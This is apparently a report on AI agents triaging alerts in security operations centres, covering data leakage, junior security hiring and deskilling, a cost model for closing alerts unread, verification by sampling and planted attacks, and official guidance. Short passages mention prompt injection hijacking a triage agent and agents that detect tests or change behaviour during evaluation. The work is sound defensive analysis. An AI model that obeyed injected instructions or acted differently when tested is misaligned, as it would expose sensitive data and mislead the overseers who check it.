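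This advice is hard to apply to triage because an agent usually reaches better verdicts when it can search more systems, and the useful ones contain sensitive information. Elastic's workflow, for example, checks personnel records to see whether an employee is about to leave. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing those records, but an attacker who controlled the agent might still be able to read them. A SOC could reduce this risk by letting the agent run only narrow queries, such as whether a named employee is leaving within 90 days, and not read the whole file.

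### Sensitive data and outside models

An organisation can also expose data without being attacked, by sending it to an outside model. Alerts can reveal names, internal addresses and weaknesses that the organisation has not fixed yet. Thurner and colleagues included data leakage among the five risks they put to practitioners, and described it as a concern for legal compliance and data protection. Of the 25 interviewees, 19 had used public commercial services such as ChatGPT.

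The danger depends on how the SOC uses the model. A company can negotiate a contract that restricts what data a provider may keep, but an analyst who pastes a log into a personal chatbot account bypasses that contract. eSentire's ban on giving GPT-4 confidential data reduced the risk but made the model less useful for triage.

Running a model on the SOC's own computers, as the university did, keeps evidence inside the organisation and avoids refusals by commercial models. During an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the hosted models that responders were using refused to help. According to the SANS Institute, the responders switched mid-incident to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own systems. SANS advises security teams to choose and test such a model before they need it.

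Running a model locally does not protect a SOC against manipulation. The model can still follow instructions hidden in an email, and an agent running on it can still leak data if it can contact outside services. Reputation lookups require some outside access, but a SOC can limit what leaves the network by having ordinary software check each lookup and allow only the address or file fingerprint the service needs.

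## Is AI closing the entry route into security work?

US employers advertised fewer security jobs in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of the three previous years, and most of the fall since 2023 was in the category that includes SOC analysts. AI may be one cause, but tight budgets and outsourcing could produce the same pattern. There is even less evidence about whether junior analysts who work with AI still learn to judge alerts, because researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions and rarely tested their skills.

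Whether AI is reducing the number of junior jobs is a separate question from whether it is reducing what junior analysts learn. Employers can cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and an analyst who keeps the job can still learn less from it.

### How many security jobs employers advertise

The most detailed recent count of job advertisements is CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). CyberSN, a staffing company, takes US advertisements gathered by the data provider JobSpikr, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the work they describe.

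| January to September | US security postings | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | |
| 2024 | 244,911 | −10.5% |
| 2025 | 320,210 | +30.7% |
| 2026 | 235,786 | −26.4% |

The latest fall in job postings is steep partly because 2025 was so strong. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the 2026 total is only about 4% below the 2024 total. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that CyberSN's researchers cannot tell whether employers want fewer security staff or have returned to normal hiring. Postings in the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, so they were low but no longer falling.

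Most of the decline in postings since 2023 was in what CyberSN calls defense, the engineers and analysts who run and monitor an organisation's protections. Defense made up 47.1% of postings in 2023 and 41.5% in 2026. Those shares imply that defense postings fell from about 129,000 to about 98,000, or 24%, while all other postings fell by about 5%.

Within defense, postings for security analysts fell by 11.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The category includes experienced analysts as well as beginners, and a change over one quarter may not last. But SC Media reported that an earlier edition of CyberSN's research had found analyst postings falling steadily for three years.

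CyberSN classed 9.5% of all postings in 2026 as entry-level, but only 7.3% of those in defense. The share was 24.1% in governance, risk and compliance (GRC), the work of tracking an organisation's risks and answering to auditors and regulators. GRC had roughly 8,400 entry-level postings and defense had 7,100, although defense had almost three times as many postings overall. Someone starting out may now have more openings in GRC than in defense, but some GRC jobs are for lawyers and don't suit a person trained as an analyst.

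Postings also fell for senior roles, by 38.9% from 2025 for chief information security officers and by 32.5% for cybersecurity directors, both larger drops than the average. This would be unexpected if AI were simply removing work from the bottom of the profession. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, told Zorz that turnover among company executives may explain the swings in leadership hiring, because new executives often delay decisions about security staff.

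Canadian counts of junior security postings are often too small to interpret. EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026) reports that an industry network found 11 junior postings among 728 (1.5%) in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 27 (4.1%) in an earlier count. The network warned that its quarters are hard to compare because it had started covering more job boards.

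### Why another count shows growth

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a more positive picture. Cisco produced it with the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that also includes Google, IBM, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. Using Indeed's data for the G7 countries, the consortium counted 9.5% more security job postings between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Postings with senior titles grew by 65.0% and those with junior titles by 5.9%.

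The two counts disagree even for the half-year that both cover, so the difference in their periods cannot explain the disagreement. CyberSN's annual totals imply about 72,100 US postings from October to December 2025, down 23% from about 93,200 a year earlier. Its counts for January, February and March 2026 were also lower than a year before. Over the same six months, the consortium recorded growth across the G7.

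Postings in the other six countries may have grown fast enough to outweigh an American decline, or the two data providers may collect and classify advertisements differently. Their figures on AI skills also differ, which suggests that method matters. The consortium found that the share of postings requiring such skills had doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. Coker reports that the share mentioning AI in CyberSN's data hardly changed, from 15.1% in the first nine months of 2025 to 14.6% in the same months of 2026.

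The 65% growth in senior titles also affects fewer jobs than it seems to, because only 6.7% of the consortium's postings had a senior title. Only 0.7% had a junior one. If the earlier half-year had 10,000 postings in those proportions, senior-titled postings would have grown from 670 to about 1,106, and junior-titled ones from 70 to about 74. The remaining 9,260, with neither kind of title, would have grown by about 5.5%.

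An employer looking for a beginner may well advertise for a "SOC analyst" without adding "junior", so the comparison probably misses most entry-level jobs. Cisco acknowledges that a title is partly a marketing choice. Required years of experience would be a better guide, but many advertisements do not state them.

The figures still suggest that employers increasingly prefer experience. Junior-titled postings grew more slowly than postings overall in both half-years the consortium measured, so their share of the total fell.

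### Why postings are not employment

Suppose a SOC has ten analysts, and three leave in a typical year, so it advertises three jobs to replace them. If only one analyst leaves the next year, it advertises one job. Its postings have fallen by two-thirds, but it still employs ten people. Low turnover doesn't threaten analysts who already have jobs, but it leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

Employers also advertise some jobs they never fill, and fill others without advertising. Many people enter security from another part of the same organisation. In a survey of 16,029 security staff by ISC2 (2025), a membership association that sells certifications, 56% had come from IT. More than a third of all respondents had taken on security duties in an IT job before moving to a security role.

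Younger people take more varied routes. Among respondents aged 21 to 29, 38% had come from IT and 23% through a cybersecurity degree. The rest had changed careers, earned a certificate, served in the military, done an internship or entered another way. A shortage of tier 1 jobs would therefore not close the whole profession to newcomers. But junior IT jobs are not a safe alternative, because Cisco and its partners list them among the jobs whose tasks AI is most likely to change.

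Official employment statistics are too broad to answer the question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (2025) lists about 182,800 information security analysts in 2024 and projects 29% growth by 2034. The occupation includes senior staff and many people who have never worked in a SOC, so entry-level jobs could disappear while the total rises. A projection from 2024 also cannot take much account of the AI agents that SOCs have adopted since then.

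### What staff and managers think AI is doing

Job advertisements do not show why an employer is hiring fewer people, so much of the evidence about AI's role comes from surveys. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals in May 2026, all of whom used AI at work. *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (SANS, 2026) reports on a survey by SANS, a training organisation, and its certification body, GIAC.

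Two security vendors, Swimlane and Barracuda, have also published surveys. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Swimlane asked SOC staff in the US and UK about their careers. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) gives the main results of that survey. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) takes its headline from Barracuda's survey.

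| Survey | Respondents | Answers about junior work |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | 856 security professionals who use AI | 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts, and 53% that it was creating new kinds |
| SANS and GIAC | 947 security managers and HR staff | 16% said AI was reducing headcount |
| Swimlane | 500 SOC staff at organisations that use AI | Nearly half expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get |
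| Barracuda | 2,000 IT and security decision-makers, 200 of them in Australia | 45% of the Australians said their firm had replaced entry-level security staff with AI |

These answers are about different things. People who told ISC2 there was less need for entry-level posts were judging how much junior work was left, but their employers may still have been hiring. Another 12% thought AI had increased the need, 19% saw little or no effect and 13% were unsure. Both majorities in the table can be right, because AI could replace some junior jobs and create others. At least 9% of respondents must have given both answers.

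ISC2 respondents' answers may also reflect how they feel about AI in general. Of those who said AI had reduced their stress at work, 59% thought it was creating new entry-level opportunities, compared with 46% of those who said it had increased their stress.

The SANS and GIAC survey report says that SOC and security analysts "lead reductions", at 32%. This figure is easy to misread as a measure of job losses, because the chart it appears in is titled as showing the roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks. An analyst who now checks an agent's draft instead of writing a report has different tasks but still has a job. The more relevant figure is the 16% who said that AI was reducing headcount, although a chart in the same report gives 18%. Neither figure separates junior staff from the rest.

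SANS also found that few employers struggle to recruit beginners. Only 4% said entry-level posts were the hardest to fill, and 63% usually filled them within three months. This is consistent with many applicants competing for few posts. Only 7% said they had not hired at entry level at all, so most of these organisations have hired beginners, though the answers do not show how many or how recently.

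Barracuda's 45% seems to conflict with SANS's 16%, perhaps partly because the Barracuda figure covers only Australia, where respondents reported cuts to entry-level jobs more often than cuts to senior ones. Across all 16 countries, the cuts affected entry-level and executive jobs about equally, according to Information Age. A firm that replaced one person would also count the same as one that replaced a whole shift.

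Swimlane's respondents were making predictions, which are weaker evidence than reports of what their employers had done. Only 1% thought the analyst's career path would stay as it was. The most common prediction was that employers would create new jobs overseeing and checking AI. Few expected the traditional roles simply to shrink. Those who thought entry-level jobs would be harder to get expected employers to demand more knowledge or offer fewer chances to gain experience.

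All four organisations have something to sell. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) describes Swimlane as an agentic AI firm, and such a firm benefits if companies believe that AI improves analysts' work. ISC2 and SANS sell certificates or courses, and both conclude that people need more training. They may be right, but their surveys are not neutral evidence of that need.

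### Budgets, outsourcing and AI

Security teams were short of money before AI agents became common. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported a hiring freeze over the past year, 36% a budget cut and 24% layoffs. Large organisations made the most cuts, and nearly half of those with 10,000 or more staff had frozen security hiring. When an employer can afford only one new analyst, it may prefer someone who needs little training.

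Budgets do not explain the whole pattern either. Hiring freezes and budget cuts were about as common in 2025 as in 2024, yet CyberSN counted 31% more postings in the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 survey was also too early to show whether budgets caused the 2026 decline.

Budget pressure and AI can combine to reduce hiring. The Wall Street Journal's *Cloudy Outlook for Cyber Jobs as AI Fills Security Gaps* (2026) reports that many security chiefs with flat budgets were moving money from labour to automated tools. A company might freeze hiring because sales are poor, then buy an AI agent to cover for the missing analyst. The agent may then be the reason the company does not hire again when sales recover. Respondents to a survey asking whether AI eliminated that job could answer either way.

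CompTIA, an IT trade group, counted 12,071 new US security postings in January 2025 and 9,215 in November, according to the same article. This 24% drop may be seasonal, because November postings in CyberSN's data for 2023 to 2025 were on average 26% below those of a typical month.

Outsourcing is another possible cause. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents said their organisation outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 19% said it brought in outside service providers. SC Media reported that CyberSN, in earlier research, attributed the decline in analyst postings to both managed security services and automation. The postings alone cannot show which mattered more.

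When a company hands triage to a managed SOC, it advertises fewer jobs and the managed SOC may advertise more. The total probably falls, because one shift of analysts at a managed SOC can monitor several customers. AI may reduce it further. Information Age reports that Arctic Wolf, which runs such a service, claims AI agents resolve 60% of its customers' investigations without a person. A company that replaces its own tier 1 analysts with such a service both outsources and automates the work.

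New regulations have also changed what employers look for. In the survey by SANS and GIAC, 68% of respondents said that regulation had a moderate or greater effect on their hiring, and 53% said it had created a need for specialists in new roles. An employer that spends its budget on a compliance specialist may have no money left to hire a junior analyst.

Too few SOCs seem to rely heavily on AI for it to explain the whole decline. Only about a third of those in Crowley's 2026 survey had made it a defined part of their work. The *SOC Rebuild Index 2026*, published by D3 Security, which sells SOC automation, quotes the same survey as calling the AI-skilled analyst "an anticipated role" that had not yet shown up in hiring. In D3 Security's own collection of job advertisements, engineering jobs outnumbered SOC analyst jobs by about three to one.

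A better test would compare junior hiring at SOCs that use AI heavily with that at similar SOCs that use it little. None of these surveys does that. The closest evidence covers young workers in general. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That makes it more plausible that AI is reducing entry-level security hiring, since AI can do triage. But the result averages over many occupations, and security differs from most of them because attackers use AI too, which may increase demand for defenders.

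### What juniors may lose when AI does routine triage

Routine triage has also served as training, and Cisco and its partners warn that AI is automating "the layer where judgment was learned". If software closes the ordinary alerts, beginners see fewer of them and are left with the difficult ones. They also have to check the software's decisions, which requires the experience they would have gained from handling ordinary alerts.

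Ian Molloy, who heads security research at IBM, told the consortium that people without expertise may be more inclined to keep approving an agent's recommendations. If so, a team that stopped training beginners could work well for years while it still had analysts who had learned by doing the work manually, and notice the lost expertise only when those analysts left.

How much practice a beginner loses depends on which part of the work AI takes over. An agent that copies values from one system to another but leaves the verdict to the analyst takes away little practice in judgement, and it could give a beginner time to study more cases. Beginners get no practice on alerts that a classifier closes before anyone sees them.

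Even the copying helps analysts learn to catch an agent's mistakes. An agent may search the wrong hour or misread an empty result, and someone who has never searched the logs by hand is less likely to notice. Managers at the university in South Florida gave the agent only to experienced analysts to guard against errors, which also meant that newcomers learned the manual method first.

However, routine triage was never complete training, because analysts seldom hear about the attacks they miss. Losing some of this practice would matter less if juniors got something better in its place.

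### Reviewing AI work and practising on simulated cases

Cisco and its partners recommend that junior staff do basic tasks by hand during set rotations and act as the main auditors of AI-generated work. They also want colleges to assign exercises in which an AI agent is confidently wrong and the student must object in writing.

Reviewing AI output could teach a beginner a lot. An agent's report shows which searches it ran and how it reached its verdict, whereas the experienced employees in Moosmann and colleagues' study rarely justified their decisions correctly. A beginner could also review more cases in a day than anyone could investigate by hand.

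Most of an agent's verdicts will be right, so a junior analyst who reviews them mainly practises agreeing. Even professional analysts often accepted wrong "harmless" verdicts in Bono's phishing trial, and juniors are unlikely to do better. They would probably learn more by investigating an alert first and then comparing their answer with the agent's. This would take about as long as working without the agent, so the SOC would have to treat the extra time as training rather than expect to save time.

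Simulated cases provide the missing feedback. An instructor who replays a recorded attack knows which alerts came from it, so they can show trainees what they missed. They can also include far more attacks than a real queue contains. The consortium compares this to airline pilots rehearsing engine failures in simulators because real ones are rare. Regulators require airlines to do this training, but a SOC would have to choose to make time for it.

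A simulated company has no real payroll office and no history of harmless network tunnels, so a trainee would still have to learn local knowledge on the job. AI agents can solve many existing exercises, including most of the questions that SIABench took from training websites. A trainee could use an agent to finish a course without learning much, unless the instructor watched the work or asked for an explanation afterwards.

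### Whether analysts are losing skills

No study seems to have directly measured whether AI makes SOC analysts more or less skilled over time. The surveys collected opinions, which are divided. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 37% said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it had not. About a third said they now spent less time on hands-on tasks, and nearly as many said they spent more.

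About a quarter of Swimlane's respondents said AI had held back their ability to build security skills. Of these, 91% found their work more satisfying, compared with 92% of those who said AI had helped them learn. Zorz concludes that managers should ask about skills separately from satisfaction, because a satisfied analyst may be learning a lot or may just have an easier job.

Analysts may also overestimate their ability to catch AI errors. More than nine in ten of Swimlane's respondents said they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but Bono's trial suggests that many of them are wrong, at least about verdicts of "harmless".

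Medicine has a more direct measurement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

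One explanation is that the doctors had got used to the software pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. A SOC analyst could fall into the same habit, since both jobs involve searching for something rare among many normal results. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. The doctors were also experienced, so their results suggest that AI may weaken existing skills, which is a different problem from preventing beginners from acquiring them.

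Learners, by contrast, may benefit from AI. Cisco cites a 2025 study by Lira and others in which people who practised writing with AI put in less effort than those who practised without it, yet did better when they later wrote without AI. The difference may be that the AI gave the writers good examples to learn from, whereas the doctors' software did part of the searching for them. A junior analyst's AI agent can likewise show how an expert would investigate an alert, or it can supply a verdict that the analyst accepts and forgets.

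A large managed SOC could settle much of this with a six-month experiment in which a randomly chosen half of its new analysts use an AI agent and the other half work by hand. Both groups would then judge the same alerts without AI, including some from attacks that look harmless. The SOC would learn whether the groups differed in skill, not just in speed or satisfaction.

### Training schemes and who pays for them

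Many organisations run training schemes for newcomers, but the available results mostly show how many people took part. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has trained more than 22,000 people since 2020, according to SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). That figure does not measure how many found security jobs or how well they did in those jobs.

The DC Tech Hub in Washington comes closer to substituting for an entry-level job. The University of the District of Columbia runs it with Accenture and two other organisations. Apprentices are paid for 12 months. They start with 15 weeks of technical training and then spend nine months on Accenture's teams. Cisco and its partners describe this scheme and four others, but say their list is not an evaluation.

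In ISC2's 2025 survey, 69% of people who entered security through an internship or apprenticeship would recommend the route, compared with 57% of all respondents. But only 3% of respondents had entered that way, and the survey could not include anyone who finished a placement and failed to find a job.

In the survey by SANS and GIAC, only 28% of employers offered internships and 21% apprenticeships. The most common obstacle to training was lack of time, at 60%, followed by lack of money, at 54%. AI could free some time, but this would help training only if managers set that time aside for it instead of clearing more alerts or cutting staff.

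An employer that trains a beginner pays the whole cost and may lose the analyst to a competitor two years later, so it is often cheaper to hire someone trained elsewhere. If every employer did that, nobody would train new analysts. There are already signs of a shortage of senior analysts. In the same survey, 55% of respondents said it took six months or longer to fill a senior post.

Pessimism about AI could make the shortage worse. James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS, fears that telling people AI will replace junior staff could discourage them from learning the basics. If the prediction proved wrong, employers would later have too few experienced analysts, and AI would not be able to do the job alone.

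## Which decisions can be delegated, and how should they be checked?

An AI system can gather evidence, draft reports and escalate alerts at fairly low risk, because an analyst sees the result and most mistakes only waste time. Letting it close alerts that no analyst will read is riskier, and makes sense only if an attack is so unlikely that reading the alert would cost more than the SOC's expected loss from ignoring it. For serious attacks, that chance may have to be as low as a few in 100,000, and a SOC would need a huge number of reviews to show that its AI meets that standard.

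### The limit for closing an alert unread

A review costs about the same whether or not the alert comes from an attack. Closing the alert unread costs nothing if it is harmless, but if it is not, the organisation suffers whatever damage a review would have prevented. Closing it is cheaper on average when:

chance of an attack × cost of missing it < cost of a review

Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing an alert takes 15 minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour, or $15, and that a missed attack costs $500,000. The SOC should then close the alert unread only if the chance of an attack is below $15 divided by $500,000, or 3 in 100,000.

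Few verdicts are that certain. If an agent rates an alert 99.9% likely to be harmless, and alerts with that rating are harmless 99.9% of the time, the chance of an attack is still 100 in 100,000, more than 30 times the limit.

The limit moves with the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Limit (attacks per 100,000 closed alerts) |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
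| A missed attack costs $5 million | 0.3 |
| A review takes half as long and costs $7.50 | 1.5 |
| A review catches only 83% of attacks | 3.6 |
| Other alerts would expose 90% of missed attacks before they did damage | 30 |

If an AI tool saves time on each review, the limit falls and the SOC should have analysts read more alerts. The limit rises if reviews are less reliable, because they prevent less damage. The 83% comes from the phishing trial, where analysts without AI advice caught that share of attacks among emails like those the agent wrongly cleared for other analysts.

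### When other alerts would reveal the attack

Many attacks set off several alerts, so a SOC can miss one and still catch the intruder. If there is a 90% chance that another alert will expose the attack in time, the expected cost of missing one alert falls from $500,000 to $50,000, which raises the limit to 30 in 100,000.

Late discovery usually costs something too. If it costs $20,000 on average, the expected cost of the miss is 0.1 × $500,000 + 0.9 × $20,000, or $68,000. The limit is then about 22 in 100,000.

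A SOC should check the 90% figure before relying on it. If the same AI system triages the other alerts, it may make the same mistake on all of them, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did on 26 attack alerts. The chance of a later warning also shrinks as an attack progresses. An intruder who is scanning a web server still has many steps to take, but one who has just gained administrator rights may need only a few more.

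### When nobody would have read the alert

The limit assumes an analyst is free to do the review. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, reports an estimate that up to 40% of alerts in a standard SOC go uninvestigated. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an analysis by the vendor Secure.com, which cites it from another source. Ndichu and colleagues call this share the uninvestigated rate and treat a high one as a sign of alert fatigue.

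Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 10 of them from attacks, and its analysts have time to read 6,000. If they choose alerts at random, they will miss four attack alerts on average, even if they judge every alert they read correctly. That is a rate of 100 attack alerts per 100,000 unread alerts.

At the error rates measured in its main test, AIDA would wrongly close, on average, about 0.3 of the 10 attack alerts. Attacks would make up just over 3 in 100,000 of the alerts it closed, which is slightly above the limit, but the SOC would miss far fewer attacks than before. If 100 of the 10,000 alerts came from attacks, the rate would be about 32 in 100,000, so the same agent can meet the limit at one organisation and far exceed it at another.

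The argument that nobody would have read the alert also weakens once the agent is working. AIDA would leave analysts about 127 escalated alerts, and they have time for 6,000. That leaves time to read almost 5,900 of the closed alerts, so the SOC can no longer say it lacked time for most of them. It may have better uses for those hours, but it should make that choice openly.

### How many closed alerts a SOC has to check

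A SOC can verify the limit by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts. If a share *p* of closed alerts come from attacks, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and a sample of 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A SOC that reviews 3,000 closed alerts and finds no attack can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 1 in 1,000.

| Share of closed alerts that come from attacks | Reviews needed if none finds an attack | Cost at $15 each |
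|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | $4,500 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | $45,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | $450,000 |
| Below 3 in 100,000 | About 100,000 | $1.5 million |

Verifying the limit in the example would cost three times as much as the attack it is meant to prevent. At 15 minutes per review, the work would occupy 12 or 13 people for a year. If reviewers found one missed attack in the sample, the SOC would need about 158,000 reviews to support the same claim.

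These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every attack. A reviewer who catches 83% of them needs about 120,000 reviews. One who can see the AI's verdict and catches only 54%, the rate for analysts in the phishing trial, needs about 185,000.

A low overall share of missed attacks can hide a much higher share in one category of alerts. Suppose 1 in 100 closed alerts concerns a new administrator account, and 1 in 1,000 of those comes from an attack. That category adds only 1 in 100,000 to the overall share, so the system could pass the test while being more than 30 times over the limit for the alerts that matter most. Sampling every category separately, as Sophos does with its classifier's closures, makes this easier to notice and lets a SOC check the riskier categories more heavily.

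### What planted attacks add

A SOC can learn more from fewer cases by staging attacks and counting how many the AI catches. If 1 in 1,000 alerts comes from an attack, the AI has to catch about 97% of those alerts to keep missed attacks below 3 in 100,000 closed alerts. Catching all of about 100 staged attacks would support that catch rate with 95% confidence. Getting the same confidence from ordinary closed alerts would take about 100,000 reviews that turn up no missed attacks.

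The saving depends on knowing how common real attacks are, which cannot be estimated from planted attacks. Planted attacks also test only the methods that the testers thought of. Testing a hundred versions of one password attack provides little evidence of how the AI would handle an intruder who uses a supplier's account, and no fixed set of tests can represent an attacker who studies the AI and adapts.

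The AI must not be able to tell that the attack is a test. An agent that can read the SOC's schedule of security exercises may correctly dismiss a planted attack as authorised. Language models can also react to subtler signs that they are being tested. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), published by Australia's cyber security centre, six government agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

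Results from one organisation may not carry over to another either. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles*, describes two simulated attacks by CISA with very different outcomes. A vendor's test on another company's network is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the SOC's own network.

Planted attacks and random samples work best together, because planted attacks measure how well the AI catches known methods and random samples can reveal kinds of misses that nobody expected. Threat hunting adds a third check, since it can find attacks that never raised an alert.

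### What official guidance recommends

Government advice is more detailed on AI agents in general than on alert triage. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance on agents written jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand an agent's independence in stages. They also say that people should approve any high-impact action in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

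Read strictly, that advice would rule out most triage agents, since alerts contain sensitive data and a missed attack can do serious damage. ASD's ACSC's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which covers the use of AI for security work, is more encouraging and gives an example of a SOC whose AI triages alerts and suppresses false positives. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the edition released in August, also lists the UK, Canadian and New Zealand agencies as authors, but not CISA.

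The defence guidance says that AI should act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Dismissing an alert can be hard to reverse in practice, because nobody will reopen it without a reason to suspect it, and the evidence may expire in the meantime. Yet dismissal seems to meet the guidance's conditions, since anyone can reopen an alert. Neither document discusses this problem, sets an acceptable rate of missed attacks or explains how many closed alerts to review. The defence guidance tells organisations to test tools in their own environment, with noisy and incomplete data, because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough.

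The UK's NCSC published further provisional advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice calls for real-time monitoring of higher-risk activity and the ability to halt an agent immediately. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the advice's three levels of autonomy: an agent may only make suggestions, may act once a person approves each step, or may act alone. Each level requires stronger controls than the one before, and an agent that closes alerts no person has read is at the third level.

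CISA's most recent advice, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026), concerns attackers who use AI agents. The agency tells organisations to decide in advance who may carry out tested containment actions during an incident. The FBI recommends letting software carry out basic containment on its own, but CISA does not discuss this option.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent goes rogue. Preparing for rogue agents does not settle which alerts a triage agent may close, because an agent that works exactly as intended can still dismiss an attack.

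### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have directly tested only two of the eight safeguards in this table, both as parts of AIDA. There is indirect evidence for two others, and the other four seem to be untested in alert triage.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence before dismissal | The agent finds nothing and assumes the alert is harmless | AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, against 40% or more for older designs, but it also differed in other ways |
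| Check for missing logs | A search finds nothing because the system recorded nothing | Apparently untested |
| Review with the AI's verdict hidden | The analyst follows a wrong verdict | Indirect, from the phishing trial, where analysts caught 83% of such attacks without a verdict and 54% with one |
| Separate challenger | The first agent overlooks contrary evidence | In AIDA, the challenger and judge cut false escalations from 43 to 12 but corrected none of the seven misses |
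| Human approval for actions that are hard to undo | A wrong containment does lasting damage | Apparently untested, though Enriquez demonstrated the danger |
| Staged expansion of authority | The SOC relies on the AI before it has evidence | Apparently untested |
| Retesting after model changes | A new model makes new mistakes | Indirect, because AIDA caught between 9.3% and 100% of attack alerts depending on the model |
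| Records for later audit | The SOC cannot trace a mistake or find others like it | Apparently untested |

A SOC that worries most about missed attacks should start with its rules for dismissing alerts. Adding a second agent to challenge the first agent's conclusions from the same evidence is more useful for reducing false alarms than for catching missed attacks. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend having redundant agents check one another's output. This may catch more attacks if the agents search separately.

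Ordinary software can detect missing logs. Before an agent treats an empty search as reassuring, the software checks whether the relevant computer was sending logs at the time of the alert. If it was not, the result is "unknown", and the alert stays open. Missing logs can also be a warning, because attackers sometimes turn off security tools. CISA advises organisations to watch for disabled tools and to keep their logs in a separate SIEM that is protected from tampering.

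Human approval is most valuable where a wrong action costs more than a short delay. Suppose acting at once against a real attack saves $20,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, immediate action pays off on average whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 1%. If wrongly isolating a login server costs $200,000, the chance has to exceed about 91%. A SOC could let software isolate laptops without approval and require a person's approval for the server.

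A SOC can expand delegation in stages, starting with one that carries no risk from wrong dismissals. The agent records a verdict on every alert, analysts triage as usual without seeing it, and the SOC compares the two. This uses the analysts' ordinary work in place of separate reviews that would cost $15 each. If the results are good, the agent can start closing one common kind of alert while analysts review a random sample. Rare kinds take much longer to check. A rule that raises 200 alerts a month needs 15 months to produce 3,000, and the SOC may have changed models by then.

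Changing the model makes earlier test results much less informative, even if the rest of the system stays the same. The SOC can test the new model on stored alerts whose causes it already knows, provided it has kept the telemetry that the agent needs to search. Even if the model stays the same, performance can decline as attackers and the network change. Ndichu and colleagues therefore recommend testing alert filters on newer alerts than those used to build them, and reporting how performance declines over time. They also recommend comparing filters at a fixed false negative rate, so that a filter can't look better just because it closes more alerts.

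Secure.com claims that AI detection tools can lose 45% to 50% of their tested accuracy in live use. Lagonsin gives no details of how this was measured, so the figure is weak evidence, but it also suggests that the tools need local testing.

Records of an agent's work can help a SOC limit repeated mistakes, though they do not prevent the first one. For example, a SOC that discovers an intruder in June can search its closed alerts for the intruder's address and find that the agent dismissed three alerts involving that address in April. To learn why, it needs records of the agent's searches and their results, the agent's instructions and the model version. The agent should not be able to edit these records. ASD's ACSC warns that complete logs of agents' work can be so large and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract, so a SOC should decide beforehand what it will need.

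### Who answers for a wrong dismissal

Guidance from ASD's ACSC says accountability for outcomes should remain with "the human cyber defender", but that could mean the analyst on duty, the manager who bought the tool or the head of security. An analyst cannot reasonably be held accountable for an alert that software closed before anyone saw it.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. Whoever allows the AI to close a category of alerts should answer for the resulting misses and for checking how many there are. Analysts should answer for the alerts they review, provided they have enough time and can see the evidence. The joint guidance on agents tells organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and the NCSC advice reported by Infosecurity Magazine calls for naming who is responsible for an agent's operation.

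Case records can be misleading about who is responsible for a decision. Elastic's "Close Case: AI Correct" button puts the analyst's name on the case whether the analyst investigated for 20 minutes or clicked immediately. Also recording how long the case was open and which evidence the analyst viewed would help show whether the analyst or the AI made the decision.

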